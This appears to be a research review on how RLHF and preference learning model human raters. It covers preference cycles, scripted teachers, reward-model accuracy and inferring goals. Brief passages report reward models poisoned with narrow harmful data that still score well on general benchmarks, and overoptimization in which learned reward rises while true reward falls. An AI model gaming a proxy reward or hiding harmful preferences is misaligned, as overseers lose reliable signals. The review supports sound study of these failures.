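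A separate simulation shows why these beliefs might matter. Dandekar and colleagues trained a machine to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, using answers from simulated raters who made an assumption about what share of its moves would be random. When half its moves were random, the machine earned an average of −7.4 if the raters had assumed the correct share. It earned −10.9 if they had assumed a tenth, having learned to walk too close to the cliffs. When none of its moves were random, it earned 7.9 if the raters had assumed this and 1.7 if they had assumed three tenths. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where a tenth of the moves were random, the machine did better when the raters assumed that none would be.

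A learner that leaves out these beliefs can also misjudge what people want. Suppose a rater likes fast journeys but doubts that the car can overtake safely, and so prefers the video in which it stays behind a slow car. A learner that assumes the regret model will infer that the rater dislikes overtaking. If engineers later make the car much better at driving, it will still stay behind slow cars, even though the rater would no longer have any reason to object to overtaking.

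### When a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A

Partial return, regret and the belief model all give each segment a single score and predict that people will usually prefer the higher one. This rules out cycles. RLHF usually pools answers from many people, though, and a group can produce a cycle even if every person in it is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers from a language model:

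| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would have to give A more reward than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

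A beats B by 2 to 1, and B beats C by 2 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A beats C by 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time. In fact, only one person in three prefers A to C.

With equal numbers of answers about each pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three options the same reward. It then predicts an even split for every pair and has a loss of 0.69, no better than chance. A model that stored the size of each of the three majorities would have a loss of 0.64. On the measure of completeness described earlier, the Bradley-Terry model would score zero for this group, although nobody in it is noisy or undecided.

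If the numbers are unequal, the result depends on which questions the designer asks. If the data include no comparisons of A with C, the learner will rank A first and predict that 80 percent of people prefer A to C. If the data instead include no comparisons of A with B, the learner will rank B first, even though the people and their preferences are the same.

How often a group's majority preferences form a cycle depends on how its members disagree. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, a majority cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent. For very large groups the figure is about 8.8 percent. Real raters don't rank answers at random, and three answers can't form a cycle if most raters agree that one is better than the other two. Cycles seem most likely where answers are good in different ways and people care about different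 things.

A designer who wants to check for cycles has to allow for chance. Statisticians call a set of choice rates weakly transitive if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. A likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the recorded answers under the best-fitting weakly transitive rates with their probability under the best-fitting unrestricted rates. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are typical of a large population, and 30 people answer each question, splitting 20 to 10. The closest weakly transitive rates keep two of the majorities and make the third pair a tie. They make the data about 5 times less probable than the unrestricted rates do, which is not overwhelming evidence of a cycle. With 90 people per question, splitting 60 to 30, they make the data about 160 times less probable.

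The Bradley-Terry model is easier to refute, because it has to treat all three pairs as ties. With only 30 people per question, the data are about 160 times less probable under this model. A designer may therefore have strong evidence against the model before having much against transitivity itself. Some data, like the earlier example with two majorities of 60 percent, count against the model without containing any cycle.

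To show that someone's preferences form a cycle, researchers must ask that same person all three questions, because pooled answers can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. Davidson and Marschak's experiment on bets did this, but choosing between bets is very different from comparing two long texts, so its results may be a poor guide to how people rate language model outputs. Having a language model make the comparisons wouldn't help, because any cycles in its answers would be evidence about the model, not people.

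If individuals are consistent but disagree, a designer can learn a separate reward function for each person or group of similar people. Someone still has to decide how to combine these functions, since no majority ranking of A, B and C exists. If individuals' own choices form cycles more often than noise would explain, even a separate reward function for each person will fail to fit those choices.

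### How often researchers ask people

Many researchers who design algorithms for learning from preferences never test them on people. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on anyone other than the authors. They list 22 that did and 23 that did not, but one entry appears in both groups, so the exact split is uncertain.

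The studies that did involve people were mostly small. Muslimani and Taylor give the number of participants for 18 of them, and the median is 19. The largest of these, by Knox and colleagues, had 143 participants but based its analysis on 50. Only 41 percent of the studies with human participants included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

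Muslimani and Taylor left out purely theoretical papers, papers available only as preprints, and work on language models. Their figures therefore mostly cover research on robots and games, and can't show how often developers of language models check their assumptions. The figures may also overstate how common testing is, because a study counts as having human participants if people supplied the feedback, even if nobody compared their answers with the behavioural model's predictions.

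Researchers who don't use people usually use a scripted teacher, a program that answers questions using the task's reward function. In some of Muslimani and Taylor's simulations, the teacher scored each segment by the sum of its rewards, called its partial return. This is inexpensive and allows thousands of repetitions. But if the learner also assumes that raters judge by partial return, a good result shows only that the algorithm works when its assumption is true.

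### Do scripted teachers give the same results?

Some evidence suggests that using a scripted teacher in place of people does little harm. Muslimani and Taylor tested their own algorithm, which treats poor behaviour as worth the minimum reward before anyone gives feedback. They had 12 people teach a simulated cart to swing up a pole and balance it by comparing 48 pairs of two-second clips. The algorithm performed about as well with these people as it had with a scripted teacher. It also beat PEBBLE, an established algorithm, in this task and in a simpler one with a pendulum and seven people.

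However, the participants were instructed to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both clips were bad, and to prefer a pole that balanced and then fell over to one that barely moved. People who follow rules like these will answer much as a script would. Christiano and colleagues had also given their raters a guide to good and bad behaviour. Such guidance is a sensible way to get useful labels, but it makes the comparison a weaker test of how people judge without it.

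The sample was also too small to show that different kinds of people get the same results. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by age, gender, education or background in computer science. But in the pendulum task, the algorithm's average final score was 642 with participants who had a computer science background and 328 with the others. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the second group had at most three people, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

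*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compared people's ratings with simulated ones. Eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained five reward functions on each person's ratings in each task, then used each function to train a robot. These robots did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

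Yet the human ratings looked quite different from the simulated ones. The simulated teacher sorted clips strictly by total reward, but people often gave different grades to clips with similar total rewards. They also chose to use anywhere from 4 to 12 grades, and sometimes gave a grade to only one clip. Kharyal and colleagues had proved that their method finds exactly the reward functions consistent with the ratings if people sort clips without error by the total reward they see in them. Their participants may have broken that assumption, or they may have sorted consistently by something the task's reward function leaves out, such as how smoothly the robot moved. The ratings don't show which of these happened. They also can't reveal a cycle of preferences, because each clip gets only one grade.

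So robots can perform similarly even when the answers that trained them are quite different. In the delivery game, too, partial return predicted people's answers worse than regret did, but it still led to near-optimal driving once there were enough answers. In tasks like these, many different reward functions lead to much the same actions. Similar performance is therefore useful evidence that an algorithm will work with people in that task, but weak evidence that its behavioural model describes how they choose.

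The way researchers measure performance adds to the problem. Kharyal and colleagues, like Muslimani and Taylor, scored the robots by the task's own reward function. If a participant preferred slower but smoother movement, and the robot learned this correctly, its score would fall. A study that asked participants whether they were happy with the trained robot might reach a different conclusion about which labels were better.

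Scripted teachers can also be less useful than people. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from ten labelled pairs per task, using a video model to guess the labels of thousands more. They used scripted labels except for one set of recordings of a hopping robot, where even large numbers of scripted labels had not worked with any of the methods they compared. With labels from people instead, their robot scored 91, about the same as the 88 scored by a robot trained directly on the task's own reward function. They don't explain what the people noticed that the script missed.

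## Does better prediction of behaviour mean better knowledge of preferences?

In the delivery game, the model that predicted people's answers better was also the better one to learn from. Prediction is much easier to measure than learning, but the two don't always improve together. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two models of how people demonstrate a task, and the one that predicted teachers' demonstrations better was no better for working out the rewards behind them.

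### Doing a task and teaching it

A literal person just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach it. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement, and watches someone to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement.

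A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. Suppose both robots start with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, and then see someone take the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to one third, because a literal person might take the pavement even if grass were allowed. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, which is far too confident if the person was just walking home and not teaching.

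Milli and Dragan proved that one of the two possible mismatches is never worse than the other. Let U(H, R) be a payoff that the person H and the robot R share, such as the accuracy of the robot's beliefs. H₀ and R₀ are the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones. Each robot is the best possible response to the person it assumes. People don't have to be so capable. The pedagogic person only has to do at least as well as the literal person when paired with the literal robot. Then:

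U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a literal robot watching a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot watching someone who isn't teaching. To put numbers on the grass example, take the squared gap between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 or 0), averaged over the two cases. Lower is better:

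| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal person | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The theorem shows that the literal robot's worst result is no worse than the pedagogic robot's, here 0.167 against 0.25. This doesn't mean a designer should always choose the literal robot. In this example, the pedagogic robot has the smaller average error if more than 60 percent of people are teaching, and the designer would need data on people to know whether that many are.

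### Sixty people on a coloured grid

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk. The participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents for each point.

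One group earned points only for their own route. The researchers told the other group that another person would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The teaching group more often visited several safe colours, and sometimes looped repeatedly over safe tiles.

The literal robot assumed that people followed the Boltzmann rule. The pedagogic robot assumed that people also valued raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Each robot guessed whichever of the eight reward functions it considered most probable. From most to least accurate, the pairs came out as follows:

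| Robot | People | Place in the theorem's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Teaching | Second |
| Pedagogic | Teaching | First |
| Literal | Not teaching | Third |
| Pedagogic | Not teaching | Fourth |

The theorem was right about the two mismatched pairs, and the difference between them was statistically significant. The surprise is at the top of the table. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the robot that didn't. That difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that assuming teaching does harm when people teach. But it found no benefit either, although the pedagogic model fitted the teachers' demonstrations better than the literal model did. (Earlier researchers had chosen the model's parameters to match human demonstrations, so this is weaker than successfully predicting new people.)

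This doesn't contradict the proof, which requires the pedagogic robot to respond perfectly to its actual teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot performed best.

They suspected that some people in the teaching group had not been teaching. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people who had nobody to teach, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of the teaching group. In a simulated population where 70 percent of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

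That explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real people must have departed from the model in other ways, but could not identify them.

They also tried a mixed model, which assumed that at each step a person follows the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best, and even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This may be because each pure model gives almost no probability to a few of the moves people made, and mixing in a little of the other model raises that probability. Using the mixed model did not make the pedagogic robot's guesses more accurate.

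### Two kinds of likelihood

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen by separating two scores. Let θ be a reward function, x a piece of behaviour, p(θ) the prior probability of the reward function, and m(x | θ) the probability that a behavioural model gives to the behaviour. With records of people whose rewards are known:

predictive likelihood = Π m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

inferential likelihood = Π [m(xᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / Σ m(xᵢ | θ) p(θ)]

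The sum in the second formula runs over every possible reward function. The predictive likelihood is high if the model assigns high probability to people's behaviour given their rewards. The inferential likelihood is high if a learner that uses the model and sees only the behaviour assigns high probability to the true rewards.

Their example has two reward functions with equal prior probability, three possible actions and nine observations, which can stand for nine people:

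| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three people with θ₁ did | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What the six people with θ₂ did | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, given θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, given θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, given θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 has a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 64/19,683. Model 2 has (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683, so the data are four times as probable under model 1 as under model 2.

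Under both models, only someone with θ₁ would choose x₁ and only someone with θ₂ would choose x₃, so a learner using either model identifies the rewards of the six people who made those choices with certainty. The learner's inferences differ only for the three people who chose x₂. Under model 1, x₂ is equally likely given either reward function, so the learner gives each person's true rewards a probability of 1/2, and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, x₂ is twice as likely given θ₂ as given θ₁, so the learner gives the true rewards a probability of 1/3 for the one person with θ₁ and 2/3 for each of the two people with θ₂. The inferential likelihood is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, so model 2 is better for inference even though it predicts behaviour worse.

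Milli and Dragan print this last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099 and would make model 1 better at both. The exponent appears to be a slip. It should be 2, because only two people in their data have θ₂ and chose x₂, and with that correction their claim holds.

Rearranging Bayes' rule shows where the gap comes from:

predictive likelihood = inferential likelihood × Π m(xᵢ) / Π p(θᵢ)

m(x) is the probability that the model gives to behaviour x when the rewards are unspecified. Both models have the same priors, so a model can predict better either by connecting behaviour to rewards more accurately or by describing more accurately what people do in general. Model 2 implies that x₃ occurs one time in six, but it actually occurs four times in nine. This error makes the model's predictions much worse but doesn't affect its inferences, because x₃ reveals θ₂ however rare it is.

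In the example, model 1 matches the frequencies in the data exactly. It infers worse only because the prior treats the two reward functions as equally common, when twice as many people have θ₂. Milli and Dragan don't discuss this. With the prior corrected to 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 only about 0.128. Model 2 had done better because its error happened to cancel the error in the prior. A designer who saw these results should therefore fix the prior and keep model 1.

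The gap can appear with a correct prior too, as long as both behavioural models are wrong. Suppose half of all raters want A and half want B. They choose the one they want 80 percent of the time, and they answer quickly 90 percent of the time, whatever they want. One model is right about speed but assumes that raters choose what they want only 60 percent of the time. The other is right about the 80 percent but assumes that half of all answers are slow. The table gives the average loss per answer, so lower is better:

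| | Predicting the choice and its speed | Inferring what the rater wants |
|---|---|---|
| Right about speed only | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Right about choice only | 1.19 | 0.50 |

The first model scores better on prediction because of a detail unrelated to what people want. If a model and its prior were both exactly right, no other model could infer preferences better on average. But designers have to choose among models that are all somewhat wrong, and a model that predicts behaviour better may be worse at inferring preferences.

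### Accurate reward models and good language models

Researchers usually test a language model's reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Nobody knows the raters' true rewards, so researchers check instead whether accurate reward models produce better systems. This is a less direct test of whether better prediction means better knowledge of preferences, because training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the reward model has learned about people.

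Reward models with very low accuracy do seem to be unusable for training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested reward models on 200 human comparisons of how AI agents handled private information. Untrained models agreed with people 43 to 52 percent of the time, close to chance, and using one directly as the reward made the trained system worse than before. Higher accuracy can help as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports its developers' own tests of two reward models, which agreed with human judges 75.6 and 81.2 percent of the time. Language models trained with them averaged 38.2 and 40.9 respectively on a set of benchmarks. This comparison covers only one pair of reward models, though.

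When more models are compared, the answer depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. In most of its tasks, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. They determined correctness mainly by checking the responses rather than asking raters which they preferred. They first tested best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

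They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some high scorers barely helped because their base model differed from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF.

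Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, and best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly but gives 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 to the responses that a language model usually writes, and gives very high and very low scores only to responses the language model almost never writes. The language model then gets almost no signal about what to change. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model of this kind can make improvement arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can produce it quickly.

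In their main experiment, accuracy on an existing set of pairs had a correlation of −0.51 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training data. The correlation was 0.83 for the spread of the scores and 0.94 for an average of spread and accuracy. These figures come from six reward models. The researchers deliberately made one of them perfectly accurate with a small spread, which partly explains the negative correlation. The "true reward" came from another reward model standing in for people. The result also applies only to early training. Over longer runs, inaccurate reward models stop helping sooner and can start to do harm.

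This problem of speed differs from Milli and Dragan's, because a reward model can rank everything as people do and still train a system slowly. A closer parallel comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, but the language model trained with one kept improving, while the performance of the language model trained with the other collapsed.

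Lai and colleagues found that reward models differ in how often they give unsound reasons for correct choices. In their example, someone's presentation has gone terribly, and a reward model correctly rates a sympathetic reply above a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A language model trained on such judgements can learn to write bullet points rather than sympathetic replies. On one benchmark, the better reward model gave unsound reasons for 40 percent of its correct choices, and the worse one for 59 percent.

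Across about seven reward models, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained system. The share of pairs in which the reward model was right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These higher correlations are probably inflated, because a language model wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, and the researchers had trained two of the reward models specifically to give matching reasons. The lower correlations may be too low, because accuracy on one of the benchmarks varied only between about 73 and 76 percent, which is little variation to correlate with quality.

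A model can also score well on average while preferring the wrong answers to the questions that matter most. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of them preferred harmful advice in 86.0 to 97.3 percent of held-out pairs, yet lost less than 5.5 points on a general benchmark, where they still scored higher than an unmodified reward model built from a different language model.

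The evidence is mixed. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that better reward models gave better results, while *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between the two. Both findings are compatible with a relationship that is strong when bad reward models are compared with decent ones but weak among decent ones, which is roughly what Malik and colleagues observed.

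### Testing recovery as well as prediction

When experimenters have assigned the rewards, they can test a behavioural model in both ways. After fitting the model on some participants, they can have the learner infer new participants' hidden rewards from their behaviour, and record how much probability it gives to the true rewards. They should also let a machine act on the inferred rewards and score it by the true ones, as Knox and colleagues did. Good prediction guarantees a small error in the inferred rewards only under conditions like those of Hong and colleagues, which a designer would have to check anyway.

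Different participants should have different rewards, because if everyone had the same ones, a learner that happened to favour those rewards would look excellent. Guessing among Milli and Dragan's eight reward functions is right 12.5 percent of the time. The experimenters should also report results under more than one prior, since a wrong prior can make a better behavioural model look worse, as it did with the nine people.

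Milli and Dragan mention fitting the behavioural model to maximise inferential likelihood directly. This requires summing over all possible reward functions, which is easy when there are eight but usually impractical when the reward function is a large neural network.

For essays or medical advice, nobody can assign the rewards in this way without changing the question, but researchers can still simulate the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a method from Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. It labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from them, and researchers can measure the gold reward throughout training. Typically the learned reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises for a while and then often falls. Like a scripted teacher, the gold model is useful for testing a learning procedure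 but can't show how people choose.

A test on people's own work avoids that problem. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts, with a reward model of each researcher's taste guiding the choice of words. They then compared the results with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy scored almost the same, 45.9 to 46.0, on a standard measure of shared words. Simply showing the language model relevant examples gave 48.9. This is useful evidence that greater accuracy did not improve the writing. But the researchers' titles are themselves behaviour, and a researcher might prefer a generated title to their own.

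It therefore makes sense to ask people about the trained system's current responses. In a small simulation, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a reward model was accurate on the system's first responses but quickly became less accurate as training changed those responses. Measuring accuracy on the old pairs would not have revealed the decline.

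Designers can also alter the inputs and see whether the reward model's preferences hold up. A designer who doesn't know the true rewards can still be fairly sure that a typing error in the question shouldn't reverse them. *Reward Auditor* (2025) scored reward models by how likely they were to fail under such changes. This score had a rank correlation of −0.881 with the performance, under similar changes, of the systems that the reward models were used to train. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of question would also help, because an overall average can hide a reversal on harmful advice.

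Finally, a designer can keep several behavioural models that predict about equally well and compare what each would have the machine do. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal robot gives a probability of one third that grass is allowed, and the pedagogic robot gives zero. If a permitted short cut is worth less than twice the harm of a forbidden one, both robots will keep off the grass, and the designer doesn't need to know which model of the person is right. If it is worth more, the literal robot will cross and the pedagogic robot won't. Watching more people take the pavement might not settle the matter, but asking one of them about the grass probably would, if the designer is willing to assume that the answer is honest.

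## How a learning system can stay tied to what people do

A test on people shows how well a behavioural model describes those people doing that task. By the time a system relies on the model, the people, the task or the wording of the questions may have changed. A designer can let the model learn from new data, combine data with theory, build a system that detects when none of its hypotheses fits, or change how people answer so that their answers fit the model.

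### Learning people's mistakes from data

A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A learning system that treats people as rational apart from noise can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a system could learn such errors from data, without a designer listing them in advance.

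They modelled a person as a planner, which here takes a map as well as a reward function as input. Their planner was a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration, a standard way of calculating how good each position is by working backwards from the rewards. To make the planner's moves match the person's, an algorithm can adjust the planner if the designer knows the rewards, or adjust the rewards if the designer knows the planner.

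A designer who knows neither faces Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They considered this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. They then tried two ways of completing it:

- **Some rewards are known.** The algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
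- **The person is close to optimal.** The algorithm first trained the planner on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

The researchers simulated twelve kinds of person on random 14-by-14 grids, with no real participants. They used six ways of planning, each with and without noise. The planners included an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, and a "naive" one that heads for a large reward without foreseeing that it will stop for a smaller one on the way.

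Learning the planner helped. A machine that acted on the inferred rewards obtained, on average, 67 percent of the best possible reward when the learner assumed optimal behaviour, and 80 percent when it assumed the Boltzmann rule. With a learned planner, the average was about 90 percent when the learner was given some of the rewards, and about 86 percent when it started by assuming near-optimal behaviour.

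However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation does. The results for the simulated person who planned optimally and without noise show how much this cost:

| How the learner modelled this person | Share of the best possible reward | Moves predicted correctly on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of optimal planning | 98% | 26% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 61% |
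| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network that started near-optimal and then adjusted | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Network that started from scratch | 3% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems right for people who make few random mistakes, since the exact calculation also did well with the biased planners when they made none. But the calculation assumed that nobody makes random mistakes, and with some planners that did, it earned only 9 percent. Averaged over all twelve kinds of person, it earned 72 percent, less than either way of learning the planner.

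The last row of the table matters more for testing. The network that started from scratch predicted moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted. Its share of the reward was the same for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that its inferred rewards carried no information about them. The exact calculation had the lowest accuracy but the best rewards. Even a correct model can't predict every move, because several moves are often equally good. A designer who chose the learner that best predicted moves on new maps would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

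A learned behavioural model therefore still needs either some known rewards or an assumption that people are near-optimal. The known rewards could come from a game where an experimenter assigns them, but the designer then has to check that people plan the same way outside the game. The assumption of near-optimality also needs checking. Most of the simulated people were near-optimal, which may be why the learner that relied on this assumption sometimes did as well as the one that knew some rewards.

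Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. The simplest version is to keep the Boltzmann formula and learn only β. Designers often set β to 1 or another convenient value and use it for every kind of feedback. But demonstrating a task with a robot arm may be much harder than saying which of two demonstrations is better, so the same person's feedback could be noisier in the first case. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) argues for fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback, and tests this in simulations and with human participants. The fitted value improved reward learning even when people departed systematically from the formula. Overestimating how rational people are could seriously harm reward learning.

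### Theory first, then data

Psychologists have combined theory and data on a much larger scale. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson, Griffiths and colleagues collected more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 choices between gambles. They first trained a neural network on artificial choices generated by an existing psychological theory, then trained it further on human choices. The network starts with the theory's predictions and adjusts them where people choose differently. This helps most when human data are scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn basic facts, such as that people prefer more money to less, from a few hundred answers. Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start works the same way, with optimal planning as the theory.

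In 2021 Peterson, Griffiths and colleagues used a large set of choices between gambles to improve the theory of how people choose. They began with a restrictive form of the theory, such as expected utility, and had an algorithm find the curve relating money to value that best fit the choices. They then relaxed one restriction at a time, for example by letting people distort probabilities or letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. If relaxing a restriction improves predictions of new choices, people probably violate it. The result, unlike a network that starts from scratch, is a formula that a designer can read, with separate parts for how much people value the money and how they treat the odds. Calling their treatment of the odds a mistake would still require a normative assumption.

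In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) studied many kinds of choices besides gambles. They compiled Psych-101, a data set of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and described each experiment in words. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments range from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. The researchers then trained an existing language model further on these records to make Centaur, which predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment.

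*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical reply, reports that Centaur predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Centaur also predicted the responses of people whose data were not used to train it. Centaur's developers then tested it on modified experiments. In the first, another team had replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets.

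Critics object to what Binz and colleagues conclude from this. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour rather than of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same method could fit data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't if both give the same answers.

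A company that only wants to forecast choices could ignore both objections, but a system meant to learn people's values can't, because Centaur contains no reward function. Someone would have to add one, along with assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

Other criticisms concern the predictions themselves. A news report in Science (2025) describes sceptics who found that Centaur could recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that its accuracy may come from a shortcut. If so, Centaur could be accurate on 160 experiments and still fail on the next one, however large its data set. Changing a task in a way that affects people but not the shortcut should expose such a problem.

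Even so, a model like this can help a designer test a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the theory that people either follow the most reliable expert or count the positive ratings. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this theory did not. In these cases, people had often chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict switch between the two rules with a weighted average of them. The new theory predicted as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to understand. Critics and supporters of Centaur also largely agree that Psych-101 is valuable.

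### Detecting that the true goal is missing

A system can have a good model of behaviour but lack the right goal among its hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't reveal this, because the probabilities of the hypotheses must sum to 1, so whichever fits least badly gains weight. In papers from 2018 and 2020, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed estimating how rational the person would appear under each hypothesis. A hypothesis that makes the person look rational is a good candidate, but if the person looks close to random under all of them, the true goal may be missing.

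Suppose a robot carries mugs of coffee, and its designer has allowed for two goals: keeping the route short and keeping the mug away from a laptop. This person actually wants the robot to keep away from them. They compare 20 pairs of routes. To keep the arithmetic simple, one route in each pair is better by exactly 1 unit under each goal. If k of the 20 answers favour the better route, the best-fitting β is:

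β = ln(k / (20 − k)), or 0 if k is 10 or less

| Goal | Answers that fit it | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 11 of 20 | 0.2 |
| Away from the laptop | 9 of 20 | 0 |
| Away from the person (not on the robot's list) | 19 of 20 | 2.9 |

A learner with β fixed at 1 and even starting odds would now give the short route a probability of 88 percent. With 200 answers in the same proportions, that probability would be nearly 100 percent. A learner that estimates β would instead have evidence that neither of its two hypotheses fits well, because the better one makes the answers only 1.1 times as probable as coin tosses would. The missing goal would make them about 20,000 times as probable as coin tosses would.

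The estimate of β also limits the damage, because when it is close to zero, the answers barely change the robot's beliefs. The robot can then keep its current plan or ask what it has overlooked.

A low β doesn't prove that a goal is missing, because a tired or careless person would produce one too. Repeating the questions can help tell these cases apart. The person in the example would give the same answer about 90 percent of the time, while someone answering at random would do so half the time.

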